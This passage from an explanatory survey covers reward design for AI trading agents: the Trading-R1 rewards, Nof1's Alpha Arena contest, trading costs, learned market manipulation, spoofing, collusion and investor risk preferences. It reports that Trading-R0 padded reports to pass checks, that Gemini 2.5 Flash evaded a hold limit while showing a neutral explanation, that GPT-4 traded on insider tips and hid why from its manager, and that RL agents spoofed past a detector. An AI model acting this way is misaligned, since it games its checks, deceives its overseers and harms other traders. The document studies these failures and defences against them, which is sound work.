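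An earlier version, Trading-R0, mixed rewards for formatting and for market outcomes from the start, and training swung between the two. Some reports had clean headings and evenly sized bullet points but nonsensical analysis or none at all, and the model padded sections with stock phrases to pass the structural checks. Trading-R1 split training into three stages, which rewarded first the report's structure, then its evidence, then its recommendation.

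The evidence stage is weaker than Trade-R1's judge. The evidence formula checks that each point has an opinion of suitable length, a quotation in italics and a named source. It doesn't check whether the quotation is real, so an invented one can earn the full score.

The final stage gives a reward of 1 for the right category and deducts up to 2.25 for a wrong one. Xiao and colleagues say they penalised false optimism more heavily because markets fall faster than they rise. However, the printed table of rewards deducts more for recommending "strong sell" before a strong rise (2.25) than for recommending "strong buy" before a strong fall (2.00). With these values, a model that cannot predict the category does best by always answering "buy", which earns −0.06 on average, compared with −0.33 for always answering "hold".

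A more serious flaw is that the printed labelling algorithm compares each day's price with earlier prices, although according to the text, labels use future returns. If the training program did the same, the model could earn its reward by describing a trend already visible in its input.

Xiao and colleagues tested the model on five large US companies and an S&P 500 fund from June to August 2024. It had the best Sharpe ratio on two of the six, one of them tied with another version of the model, and general-purpose models did best on the other four. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio measured over three months is about 2. The researchers kept those months out of training, but the training data continued until May 2025, so the model had learned from news and prices that came after the test period. The roughly 100,000 training examples cover only about 5,000 combinations of share and day, each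 in 20 versions.

Both models depend on rewards that score a written argument, while AllocFlow is scored only on its portfolios. AllocFlow produces no written reasons that the reward could corrupt, but this also means an investor has no explanation to check.

### Objectives given in a prompt

Many language-model traders receive no reward. The designer describes the goal in a prompt, and the model's parameters stay the same whether it makes or loses money. The goal the agent pursues therefore depends on how a general-purpose model interprets the prompt.

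In October 2025, the research lab Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures with real money, in a contest called Alpha Arena. The models could go long or short and use leverage. Each model's only goal was to "maximize PnL" (profit and loss), according to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. Every two or three minutes, each model received prices, the state of its account and its Sharpe ratio so far. Nof1 included the Sharpe ratio to discourage excessive risk.

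The first season ended on November 3. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances.

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

Together, the models lost about 30% of their money in 17 days. They behaved very differently despite having the same instructions. Qwen took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's or Gemini's. Claude rarely bet on falling prices, while Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini often did.

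An instruction to maximise profit doesn't specify how much risk to take, and neither does a Sharpe ratio, because it is the same at every stake, as in the coin-toss game. Just over two days into the season, Claude's account was worth $12,296 and held positions worth about $91,200. A 13% fall in its three currencies would have wiped out the account.

Nof1's prompt encouraged large bets. In early trials, the models traded so often that fees dominated their results, so Nof1 told them to make fewer, larger trades, allowed leverage and linked the size of each position to the model's stated confidence. But that confidence appeared unrelated to how well the models traded.

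In one trial, a model obeyed the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose, which is close to reward hacking but happened without any training. Nof1 had limited Gemini 2.5 Flash to three "hold" decisions in a row. The model's private reasoning included a complaint that it couldn't hold a fourth time. The model then made a nominal change to its trading plan, gave a neutral explanation in the field that Nof1 could see, and went back to holding.

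The ranking is weak evidence of which model trades best. An annualized Sharpe ratio estimated from 17 days of trading has a standard error of about 4.6, and Nof1 warned that rankings had changed from one run to another. In a live currency-trading trial by HKU Business School, Qwen again made the largest profit, 9.9%, but DeepSeek lost 15.1%. Models that traded more or took more risk did not reliably earn more.

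### Thousands of prompted traders

Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report a much larger record in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. Their company ran two systems in which users set an agent's objective with written instructions and five sliders, including one for risk tolerance. In the first, 3,505 agents traded small cryptocurrencies with real money for 21 days in February and March 2026. The median account lost about half its value, and only 16% made a profit. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees. The second system started in June with more than 500 agents trading futures, mostly with simulated money at live prices. Together they also lost money, even before fees.

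The risk slider was a poor proxy for risk. Each step up raised the agents' leverage by about 0.4, but the agents hardly adjusted leverage to market conditions. Median leverage was 5 in both the calmest and the most volatile markets, although volatility differed almost sixfold. At that leverage, a typical hourly price move changed the money backing a position by about 1.5% in the calmest markets and 9% in the most volatile. The share of positions that the exchange would have closed by force, because losses had used up that money, rose from 0.7% to 4.3%.

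In the first system, the trading-frequency slider limited agents even when their written instructions urged them to trade, while in the second, written instructions routinely overrode the slider. Users could not tell from the controls alone which statement of the objective would take precedence.

Details that nobody intended as part of the objective also affected the agents' choices. The second system showed agents a list of the three currencies with the largest recent gains. Agents chose the third-ranked currency 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list, although the two were otherwise similar.

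Barton and colleagues' data also show how little a short contest can reveal. Agents with identical prompt templates had results about $3,500 apart. In one comparison, moving an agent's schedule by 15 minutes turned a loss of $88 into a gain of $21. The researchers then gave three leading models the same 416 recorded situations and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. When the researchers repeated some of the situations, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases and two Qwen models changed theirs in 90% to 95%. These changes had no measurable effect on decision quality.

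Asking agents to reason more carefully did not make them safer. The designers told them to calculate how far the price could move before the exchange closed a position. Agents did this in 45% of new trades but chose the same position sizes. The exchange forcibly closed 5.8% of those trades, compared with 1.2% of the rest, probably because agents made the calculation when they were already planning an aggressive trade.

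A rule in the trading software would have worked better. Barton and colleagues estimate that closing every position automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points per position. More than half of the improvement would have come from avoiding forced closures. The agents would still have lost money, because the rule limits losses without improving their forecasts.

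## Trading costs, market manipulation and collusion

Trading in large stock markets costs far less than the prompted agents paid to trade small cryptocurrencies, but an agent that trades every day can still lose its whole profit to costs. A reward based on profit often excludes these costs or includes inaccurate estimates of them. It also doesn't account for whether the trades are legal or how much other traders lose.

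### Fees, spreads and price impact

The most visible cost is the fee that a broker or exchange charges. A trader also pays the bid-ask spread, the gap between the highest price anyone offers to pay and the lowest price anyone will accept. If those prices are $99.95 and $100.05, a trader who buys a share and immediately sells it loses $0.10, or 0.1%. A large order also moves the price against the trader, because it uses up the best offers and the rest of it trades at worse prices. This cost is called price impact.

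Fees and spreads grow in proportion to the size of a trade, but price impact grows faster. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* describes a rule that fits many markets, the square-root law:

price change = Y × σ × √(Q/V)

Here Q is the size of the order, V is the average daily trading volume, σ is the daily volatility and Y is usually between 0.5 and 1. If σ is 2% and Y is 1, buying 1% of a day's volume raises the price by 0.2%, and buying 4% raises it by 0.4%. The larger order has twice the impact cost per share and four times as many shares, so its total impact cost is eight times as high.

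### A winning strategy that loses money

Suppose an agent can buy $1 million of a share each morning and sell it in the evening. Over 240 trading days, it forecasts gains before costs of 0.02%, 0.06%, 0.10% and 0.22%, each on 60 days, and these forecasts are accurate on average. In a simulator without costs, the agent trades every day and makes $240,000.

In the market, the agent pays the 0.1% spread and a fee of 0.01% each way, or $1,200 a day. Its costs for the year are $288,000, so it loses $48,000. More training in the same simulator wouldn't help, because trading every day is the best policy there.

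The designer can subtract costs from the reward:

reward = profit before costs − w × costs

The agent then trades only when the expected gain is above w × 0.12%. The table shows its earnings after actual costs.

| Weight w | Days traded | Profit after actual costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | −$48,000 |
| 0.4 | 180 | $12,000 |
| 1 | 60 | $60,000 |
| 2 | 0 | $0 |

The right weight w on the cost term is 1 if the cost estimate is accurate and both terms are in the same units. Underestimating costs by 60% has the same effect as setting w to 0.4. Mixing units can do more damage. If the designer subtracts costs in dollars from a differential Sharpe ratio, which is often between −1 and 1, a $1,200 penalty outweighs the main reward and the agent stops trading.

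A designer can avoid choosing a weight for trading costs by deducting them from wealth before calculating the return. *Dynamic Portfolio Optimization via Augmented DDPG with Quantum Price Levels-Based Trading Strategy* (2025) multiplies each period's growth by 1 − μ, where μ is the commission rate times the total change in portfolio weights. Suppose a portfolio is split equally between two shares and one rises 10%. The weights drift to 52.4% and 47.6%, so restoring the split means selling 2.4% of the portfolio and buying the same amount of the other share. At a commission rate of 0.1%, μ is 0.1% × 4.8%, or 0.0048%. With log returns, the deduction becomes a separate term, ln(1 − μ), which already has the right weight.

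### Which cost formula to use

*Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* trained agents with two cost formulas: a flat 0.1% charge, and one based on the Almgren–Chriss model of price impact, which charged more per share for larger orders. With the flat charge, one agent replaced 19% of its portfolio a day and spent an average of $200,000 a day on trading. With the second formula, the same algorithm replaced 1% a day and spent $8,000. Its total return in the test fell only from 22% to 18%, and its Sharpe ratio rose from 0.8 to 0.9.

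Each agent was tested with the same cost formula it was trained on, so the flat-charge agent's 22% return probably overstates what it would have earned in a real market, where its large orders would have moved prices. After the researchers tuned the training settings, the more realistic formula reduced one algorithm's return from 34% to 25% but raised another's from 24% to 30%.

Costs can also change how an agent trades. *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an agent to protect an options position against changes in price and volatility. The best policy without costs is to follow a textbook formula, but when trading had costs, the agent followed the formula more loosely and traded more smoothly, especially in options, which cost more to trade than the underlying asset.

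### Learning to move the price

An agent trained in a backtest can't learn about its own price impact, because recorded prices don't react to its orders. It can learn this in a simulator where prices react, but there it could also profit by moving the price.

Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, compared trading in a simulated market that reacts to orders with trading at prices fixed in advance, as in a backtest. The market had 900 ordinary traders, who responded to the share's underlying value, recent price trends and random noise. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and recombines the most profitable candidates, searched for the best sequence of 800 decisions to buy, sell or wait, without being given a strategy. In the reacting market, the winning sequence bought heavily, which set off a rise that trend-followers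 continued, and then sold to them at higher prices. With fixed prices, the algorithm bought while the share was cheap.

Mizuta ran the whole search once. The ordinary traders also used the same random numbers every time, so the algorithm fitted its decisions to one particular market. The result shows that an algorithm searching for profit can end up manipulating the market, but not how often it would or whether the same trades would work in other markets.

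Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, studied a market without trend-followers. In their simulator, price impact is permanent but not proportional to order size, so a trader can buy and sell the same number of shares and profit purely from moving the price. After 500 training episodes, a reinforcement learning agent found profitable strategies of this kind when volatility was moderate. It did better than a method that knew the correct formula but had to estimate its parameters. When volatility was high, no method made a statistically significant profit.

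The reward as printed weakens this result. It credits the agent with the price of each share bought, which favours buying at every step. The rules then force the agent to sell everything at the end. Tsaknaki and colleagues report that reversing the sign makes the agent sell first, so part of the pattern may come from the reward and the forced sale.

Profits like these can depend on the simulator's formula for price impact. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) links learned manipulation to a square-root rule. Under that rule, a network with only 162 parameters learned a repeating cycle of manipulation and averaged a 50% return over 20 test runs. Adding price impact to a simulator can therefore correct one error and introduce another. An agent that exploits the formula will probably lose money in the real market if the formula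 is wrong, and may break the law if it is right.

### Misleading orders

Spoofing means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone accepts, usually to create a false impression of supply or demand. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) used reinforcement learning to study what encourages traders to spoof. Tsaknaki and colleagues point out that the study defined the manipulative actions in advance, so the agent learned only when to use them.

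In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) gave an agent only ordinary actions, such as buying, selling, placing an order below the current price and cancelling it. The reward was realised profit minus a small charge for each message to the exchange. The simulated market had about 1,000 other traders, including ten fast ones that predicted prices from unfilled orders. The agent learned to place and cancel orders in a way that misled the fast traders, and it made an average of $61,764 a day. A detector trained on a hand-written spoofing program gave the agent's behaviour an average score of 0.755, where 1 means certain spoofing.

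Byrd had already checked that spoofing was possible with these actions and more profitable than honest trading. The experiment therefore shows that a profit reward can lead an agent to spoof when spoofing is profitable, but not how often such opportunities arise in real markets.

A language model can break trading rules without being trained on profit. In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had GPT-4 act as a trader under pressure to improve its results, then gave it a tip about a coming merger. The model usually traded on the tip, although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, and hid the real reason from its manager. In *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), Biancotti and colleagues asked several models to run a financial firm that could pay its debts with customers' money. The models differed widely in how often they did this, and their choices depended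 partly on the expected profit and the regulations described in the prompt.

### Collusion without communication

Traders can also profit at others' expense by competing less. Suppose two traders know that an asset is worth $12 more than its current price, and each share they buy raises the price by $1. If each buys 4 shares, the price rises by $8 and each makes 4 × $4 = $16. Neither could do better by changing only their own order. If each buys 3 shares, the price rises by $6 and each makes $18, the most they can earn by acting as a cartel. But one could then buy 4.5 shares instead of 3 and make $20.25, which would cut the other's profit to $13.50. A cartel therefore usually needs a way to punish members who trade too much.

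Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put Q-learning agents into a market like this. A new asset appears in each period. Each agent sees its value, along with the previous period's value and price, then chooses among 15 order sizes. The agents can't communicate. The market also contains noise traders who place random orders, investors who ignore news about the asset's value, and a market maker who sets the price. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each setting, usually with two agents.

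The agents reached profits above the competitive level in two ways:

- **Punishment.** With little noise trading and many investors who ignore news, the price reveals how heavily the agents have traded. The agents learned to trade cautiously after a moderate price movement and heavily after a large one. When the researchers forced one agent to place a larger order, both traded heavily in the next period and earned less than usual. Profits were about 10% above the competitive level, three-quarters of the way to a full cartel. They fell to the competitive level when the researchers hid the previous price from the agents.
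- **A learning bias.** With a lot of noise trading, a large order sometimes makes a big loss through bad luck. The agent then avoids large orders and rarely finds out that it was unlucky. After a lucky large order, it tries again and corrects its estimate. Both agents end up placing small orders, which raises their joint profit. If one places a larger order, the other doesn't react.

Dou and colleagues call these mechanisms "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". Both make prices less informative and the market less liquid. In the low-noise setting, the agents' profits came almost entirely from the investors who ignored news.

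### Objections to the collusion experiments

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it normally implies a secret agreement, and the researchers rule out any agreement or intent. The objection is strongest for the learning bias. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers might not count this bias as collusion, but argue that it harms the market in much the same way.

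Speed is a more practical problem. The agents needed 20 million to 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy, which would take about three to 8,500 years at one trade per second during US market hours. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train agents in simulators before using them. But those agents learn how simulated rivals respond, and real ones may behave differently. Collusive profits also shrank as the number of agents grew, at least beyond the first few.

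Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether trading agents punish a rival for deviating. They copied a running market, forced one agent to deviate in the copy and compared its rival's behaviour with that in the original. Their Q-learning traders covered 86% of the distance from competitive to cartel trading, yet the rival never reacted and the deviation was profitable. An agent that optimised only its current-period reward, and so couldn't be deterred by later punishment, traded even more cautiously. With less noise, the rival reacted weakly, but deviating was still profitable.

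These results support the learning bias but cast doubt on how easily the punishment mechanism arises. They don't rule out that mechanism, because Dou and colleagues find that it requires many investors who ignore news, and Tran and Yu's market has no counterpart to them.

Tran and Yu also trained small language models to trade against copies of themselves. One model learned to set its order size to the asset value given in its prompt. In one market, this strategy earned 15% more than competitive trading, as much as a cartel would. But the model traded the same way with no rival present, so high profits alone can't show that agents are colluding. GPT-5.5, which they prompted without further training, traded at close to the competitive level.

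Real markets could also be worse than these experiments suggest. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that agents trained on similar data or built on the same model may make the same errors. Many identical errors are harder for a market to absorb than many independent ones.

### Who is responsible

Some market abuse laws depend on intent, a concept that is hard to apply to a trained agent. Byrd notes that US guidance on spoofing excludes merely reckless trading, so an agent that spoofs without its owner's knowledge might not break the rule. Dou and colleagues describe a similar gap in competition law, which relies on finding communication or evidence of shared intent.

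Regulators have recently said that firms are responsible for controlling their systems. In December 2025, FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, listed "misaligned or poorly designed reward functions" among the risks of AI agents, because they could lead an agent to harm investors, firms or markets. FINRA also reminded firms that their existing obligations apply to generative AI, according to a summary by the law firm Debevoise, *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). This makes it harder for a firm to blame the model, but doesn't settle whether an offence that requires intent has taken place.

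According to Charles Russell Speechlys, UK rules require firms to stress-test trading algorithms, assess their own compliance every year and keep a kill switch that can immediately withdraw unexecuted orders. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed firms' controls and found that simulation tests often lacked sophistication and focused on whether systems worked rather than how they behaved towards the market, according to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*. Byrd's spoofing agent could easily pass such a test, because it worked as designed and made money.

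A-Team Insight reports that the FCA has also considered scenarios in which agents collude or spoof without anyone planning it. In July 2026, a review led by FCA executive director Sheldon Mills recommended that the FCA monitor the shift to autonomous models and use AI in its own supervision, according to MLex's *UK finance regulator told to prepare for increasingly capable AI* (2026). The recommendations are addressed to the FCA's board and don't change who is liable.

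### Penalties in the reward or limits outside it

Byrd tested three ways to stop the agent from spoofing. The first removed its ability to place waiting orders and cancel them. The second reduced the reward for a profitable trade according to the detector's score. The third left the reward unchanged but made the agent less likely to choose actions that the detector would flag.

| Agent | Detector score | Agent's daily profit | Fast traders' average result |
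|---|---|---|---|
| Profit reward only | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Reduced reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Flagged actions less likely | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |
| No waiting orders | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |

Byrd concludes that the two agents guided by the detector stayed profitable without learning to spoof. But the last two columns show that both agents earned about 50 times as much as the one that couldn't spoof, and that the fast traders lost almost 50 times as much. The agents may have found misleading sequences of orders that the detector didn't recognise, and Byrd acknowledges that this kind of guidance can't inhibit behaviour the detector misses.

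The penalty is also too small to make honest trading more rewarding than spoofing. Byrd multiplied the profit by one minus the detector's score. At a score of 0.755, the spoofing agent would keep about a quarter of its reward, or roughly $15,000 a day, compared with $405 for honest trading.

Removing the actions worked better in this experiment, but it also prevented legitimate waiting orders, which market makers depend on. It also wouldn't stop the manipulation in Mizuta's market, which required only ordinary purchases and sales. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* caps each trade in its simulator at a share of daily volume. Such a cap would limit how far one order could move the price. An agent could still split a large purchase into many small ones, so the cap would also have to cover its total trading over a longer period.

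Collusion is harder to prevent with either method. No single cautious order breaks a rule, and a penalty on excess profit would require knowing what competitive traders would have earned. Two changes to how the agents learn worked in simulation. Hiding the previous price removed the punishment mechanism, and Tran and Yu report that the learning bias disappears when agents also update their estimates for actions they didn't take. Hiding past prices would be impractical for most real traders. The second change requires calculating what the agent's other orders would have earned, which depends on an accurate model of price impact.

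## Measuring an investor's preferences and writing them into the objective

Designers can use penalties and position limits to keep an agent from manipulating a market, but they still have to learn how much risk the investor wants to take. They usually do this by asking the investor questions or studying past investments, and then they have to turn the answer into a reward. In the coin-toss game, a modest error in either step can leave the investor worse off than holding cash.

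### Risk questionnaires

Robo-advisers, which manage clients' money automatically, usually start with an online questionnaire. *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) describes how Wealthfront asked clients how they would react to a large market fall and whether they cared more about maximising gains or minimising losses, or about both equally. Wealthfront combined the answers with facts such as the number of years to retirement.

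Another way to estimate ρ, the risk aversion in a power utility function, is to ask investors for the largest loss they would accept on tails if a fair coin toss raised their wealth by 50% on heads. An answer of 33% implies ρ = 1, 25% implies ρ = 2 and 20% implies ρ = 3. In the coin-toss game, investors with these values should stake 25%, 12.5% and 8.3% of their wealth, respectively. If a client answers 25% when their true limit is 20%, the agent will therefore bet 50% more than it should.

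Real answers can easily be that imprecise. Alsabah and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment in which the same investors' scores on six standard questionnaires correlated only weakly. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives 0.5 as the lowest acceptable correlation between two measures of the same thing, and 0.8 as evidence that a measure gives consistent results when repeated. Even 0.5 is a low standard for choosing a portfolio. At that correlation, if scores are normally distributed, an investor who scores one standard deviation above average on one questionnaire has a 28% chance of scoring below average on the other.

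People also accept more risk in hypothetical choices than in real ones, and a question about a crash can't reproduce the feeling of losing money in one. A good result for one measure doesn't mean that others will do as well. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. Stability over time varied considerably with the type of measure, the area of life and the respondent's age.

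*Risk Screening on the Financial Market* (Wahl and Kirchler, 2020) reports that investment institutions often use a few untested questions just to meet legal requirements, and that investors often end up with portfolios that are too cautious or too risky for them. According to a review from the CFA Institute, a questionnaire from 1964 remained a standard method for 30 years although it predicted investment behaviour poorly. It asked people for the lowest chance of success at which they would take a risk in each of 12 situations. On better questionnaires, people who score as more willing to take risks tend to own more shares and hold less cash.

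Language models can replace the form with a conversation. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 64 participants, who acted out written descriptions of investors. A model asked each participant questions for about five minutes, until it judged that it had enough information. It often identified the investor's preferences as well as human advisers did, but it struggled when those preferences conflicted and did much worse with a risk-taking investor who looked for undervalued companies. When it got the preferences wrong, its advice had little effect or steered participants towards unsuitable shares. Participants preferred a model with an extroverted personality even though its advice was worse, so client satisfaction is a poor check on quality. The participants were also acting out fixed preferences, which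 is easier than working out their own.

Language models also have default risk profiles. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026), GPT's answers to a risk questionnaire were moderately aggressive, Gemini's were moderate and Llama's were more conservative. The answers of all three adjusted when researchers assigned the models an age, a level of wealth or a tolerance for risk. If a client leaves out any of these details, the choice of model may affect how much risk the client takes.

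### Inferring preferences from past choices

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Someone who stakes 12.5% in the coin-toss game, for example, behaves like an investor with ρ = 2. *Learning Risk Preferences from Investment Portfolios Using Inverse Optimization* (2020) applies a similar idea to mutual funds. It estimates the weight on risk that would make a fund's holdings the best choice under a mean-variance score, and lets that weight change over time. The estimated weight describes how the manager invests, which may not match what the fund's clients want.

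In *G-Learner and GIRL*, Dixon and Halperin (2020) designed a method called GIRL for people saving for retirement. It assumes that savers dislike paying money in, missing a target value and incurring trading costs. The target is a mixture of a benchmark and the current portfolio grown at a desired rate. Savers make better trades more often but don't always make the best one, so the model assigns a probability to every trade. GIRL then searches for the reward parameters that make the observed trades most probable.

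Dixon and Halperin tested it on a simulated saver who traded 99 shares and a bond over 30 quarters.

| Parameter | True value | Recovered value |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the current portfolio in the target | 0.4 | 0.406 |
| Penalty for missing the target | 0.001 | 0.000987 |
| Desired growth factor per quarter | 1.01 | 1.0912 |
| Trading costs | 0.15 | 0.149 |

They describe the recovered values as close to the true ones, but the third row contains a large error. A factor of 1.01 means growth of 1% a quarter, or about 4% a year, while 1.0912 means about 42% a year. An agent using the recovered values still earned almost the same average returns as the original. So matching an investor's results doesn't prove that an agent has learned the investor's goals, and the difference could matter in a market unlike the one it learned from.

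This was also an easy test, because the simulated saver followed the same type of reward and decision rule that GIRL assumes. The penalty is based on the squared distance from the target, so it penalizes beating the target as much as missing it by the same amount. Dixon and Halperin reduce this problem by setting the target well above the portfolio's expected value.

They suggest that a robo-adviser could infer the rewards of the best human investors and offer clients an agent that imitates them. Such an agent would copy those investors' appetite for risk along with their skill, and some of the best records would be due to luck.

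Inverse reinforcement learning usually treats the discount factor γ as known. *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) tries to infer an investor's utility function and time preference together, and says that existing algorithms don't apply directly to this problem.

### Advisers that learn by asking

Alsabah and colleagues designed a robo-adviser that combines observation with questions. Each month it either chooses a mix of shares and Treasury bills itself or asks the client to choose. Asking costs the client 0.08% of the account, which is an hour's pay ($29.51) divided by the average account ($37,500).

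The client's score for a portfolio is its average return minus θ times its variance, so θ is half of κ, the weight on risk in the mean-variance score. In a market with medium volatility, shares earn 0.675 percentage points a month more than Treasury bills, with a standard deviation of 4%. The best share of wealth to put in them is

0.00675 / (2θ × 0.04²)

so a client who chooses 40% reveals a θ of about 5.3.

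The simulated clients make mistakes, acting in each choice on a θ that can be up to 3 above or below the true value. A client who should hold 40% in shares might therefore choose anything from 25% to 92%. The adviser asks five times in each of three types of market, averages the answers and then invests without asking again. After five answers, its estimate of θ is typically within 0.8 of the true value, which would mean holding between 35% and 47% in shares for the same client.

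Estimating θ to the nearest 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about 4,800 answers. Five are enough here because small errors do little harm: if the estimate is off by 0.8, the client loses only 2% to 3% of what shares add to the score. Within two simulated years, the adviser did almost as well as one that knew θ from the start. It also did better than clients who chose for themselves every month, even when choosing had no cost, because averaging removed much of the effect of the clients' mistakes.

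The simulation assumes that clients' answers are right on average. If a real client's answers were always too cautious, asking more questions would only make the adviser more confident in the wrong answer.

### Losses, mistakes and goals

Alsabah and colleagues estimate θ separately for each type of market because clients of the robo-adviser Betterment tended to take more risk after markets had done well. These estimates show how preferences change, but not which preference an agent should follow. If a client wants 60% in shares in good times and 30% after a crash, an agent that has learned both preferences will sell shares after prices have fallen. The client may welcome the safety or later regret the sale.

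Behaviour may also change for reasons unrelated to attitudes to risk. *Does the COVID-19 pandemic lockdown affect risk attitudes?* describes the influential argument of the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker that preferences are stable, and that people's choices change because of changes in prices, income and other circumstances. It also cites a review that found risk attitudes moderately stable over time.

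In the coin-toss game, an investor with log utility who has 100 but must repay a debt of 50 can risk only the other 50, and stakes a quarter of it, or 12.5. If losses reduce total wealth to 80, the stake falls to 7.5, which is 9.4% of wealth instead of 12.5%. The investor looks more cautious after losing money, but the utility function hasn't changed.

An investor with no debt and a ρ of 2 would make the same first bet. So would an investor with no debt and log utility who wrongly believes that heads comes up only 47.2% of the time.

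| Investor | Stake at wealth 100 | Stake at wealth 80 | Best stake for an agent that knows the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 2 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Log utility, underestimates heads | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Log utility, owes 50 | 12.5% | 9.4% | A quarter of wealth above 50 |

An observer who sees only the first bet can't distinguish between these investors. A second bet after a loss identifies the one with the debt. To separate the other two, the observer has to find out what they believe about the coin.

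Saving for a pension can cause the opposite error, making an investor look less risk-averse than they are. Suppose an investor with log utility has savings of 100 and will certainly add another 100 before retiring. The investor can treat the total as 200 and stake 25% of it, which is 50, or half of current savings. An observer who saw only the savings account would infer a ρ of 0.5 rather than 1. As retirement approaches and fewer contributions remain, the stake falls towards 25% of savings, although the investor's attitude to risk hasn't changed.

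An investor's debts, contributions and dates belong in the agent's state, where they can change without altering the utility function. The agent also needs to know the investor's own tolerance for risk. In 2019, according to Alsabah and colleagues, Betterment considered clients' age, income, time horizon and goals but not their own risk tolerance.

Dixon and Halperin describe objectives that use a financial goal directly. One maximises the probability of reaching a target. Suppose an investor with 100 needs 110 after two coin tosses, each of which gains 50% of the stake on heads and loses 40% on tails. The agent can stake 20 and then, if the first toss is tails, stake 36. This reaches the target 75% of the time, but two tails leave the investor with 77.6. Like Roy's safety-first rule, this objective ignores the size of the shortfall. Another objective maximises the expected amount by which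 wealth exceeds the target. It doesn't penalise shortfalls, so in this example the agent would bet everything on both tosses.

### Power utility in the coin-toss bet

Once a designer has an estimate of ρ, power utility turns it into a stake. The investor maximises the average of W^(1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ), where W is final wealth, or of ln W when ρ = 1. For one toss, the best stake f satisfies

0.5 × (1 + 0.5f)^(−ρ) = 0.4 × (1 − 0.4f)^(−ρ)

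Writing k for 1.25^(1/ρ), the solution is

f = (k − 1)/(0.5 + 0.4k)

This gives 25% for ρ = 1, 12.5% for ρ = 2 and 8.3% for ρ = 3, so the stake is close to 25% divided by ρ. The number of tosses left doesn't affect the stake, because power utility depends on proportional changes and the tosses are independent.

The next table shows the guaranteed change in wealth per toss that each investor would consider as good as betting each stake.

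| Investor | Stake 25% | Stake 12.5% | Stake 8.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 1 | +0.62% | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| ρ = 2 | 0.00% | +0.31% | +0.28% |
| ρ = 3 | −0.61% | +0.15% | +0.21% |

An agent trained on log returns stakes 25%. An investor with ρ = 2 would value that exactly as much as not playing. For an investor with ρ = 3, letting the agent play 100 tosses is as bad as a certain loss of 46%, while playing them with the right stake for that investor would be as good as a certain gain of 23%.

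Alsabah and colleagues' assumptions suggest that many investors are more cautious than a log investor, who would borrow to hold about 4.2 times their wealth in shares in the paper's medium-volatility market. The simulated clients hold between 20% and 100% in shares, which corresponds to a ρ of roughly 4 to 17. Alsabah and colleagues chose this range to match typical retail portfolios, and say it is of the same magnitude as published estimates. Some real investors may hold few shares because of debts or mistaken beliefs, so their true ρ could be lower. Even so, an agent trained on log returns by default will probably take too much risk for many clients.

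A simpler option is quadratic utility, which usually means the mean-variance score. Borrageiro, Firoozye and Barucca (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Systematic FX Trading*, used it to train a currency-trading agent because the differential Sharpe ratio penalises large gains. The mean-variance score also penalises gains, but only those more than 1/κ above the average return. If κ is 5, that threshold is 20 percentage points, far more than a major currency normally moves in a day. Over a seven-year test, the agent had a compound return of 9.3% after trading and funding costs. Borrageiro and colleagues had also improved the inputs and the learning method used in earlier work, so the result doesn't show how much the utility function helped.

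### Recursive utility

Power utility uses one number, ρ, for two different preferences. A higher ρ means that an investor dislikes risk more and also dislikes uneven spending more, even when there is no risk. Suppose an investor will spend 50 this year and 150 next year, both guaranteed, and weights the years equally. With ρ = 3, they would be just as satisfied spending only 67 each year. Someone could easily dislike risk that much without disliking uneven spending as strongly.

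Recursive utility, which the economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin developed in the 1980s, uses separate numbers for these preferences. The value V of the investor's position today combines current spending C with M, the guaranteed future value that the investor would consider as good as the uncertain one:

V = [(1 − γ) × C^a + γ × M^a]^(1/a), where a = 1 − 1/ψ

M = [average of (next period's V)^(1 − ρ)]^(1/(1 − ρ))

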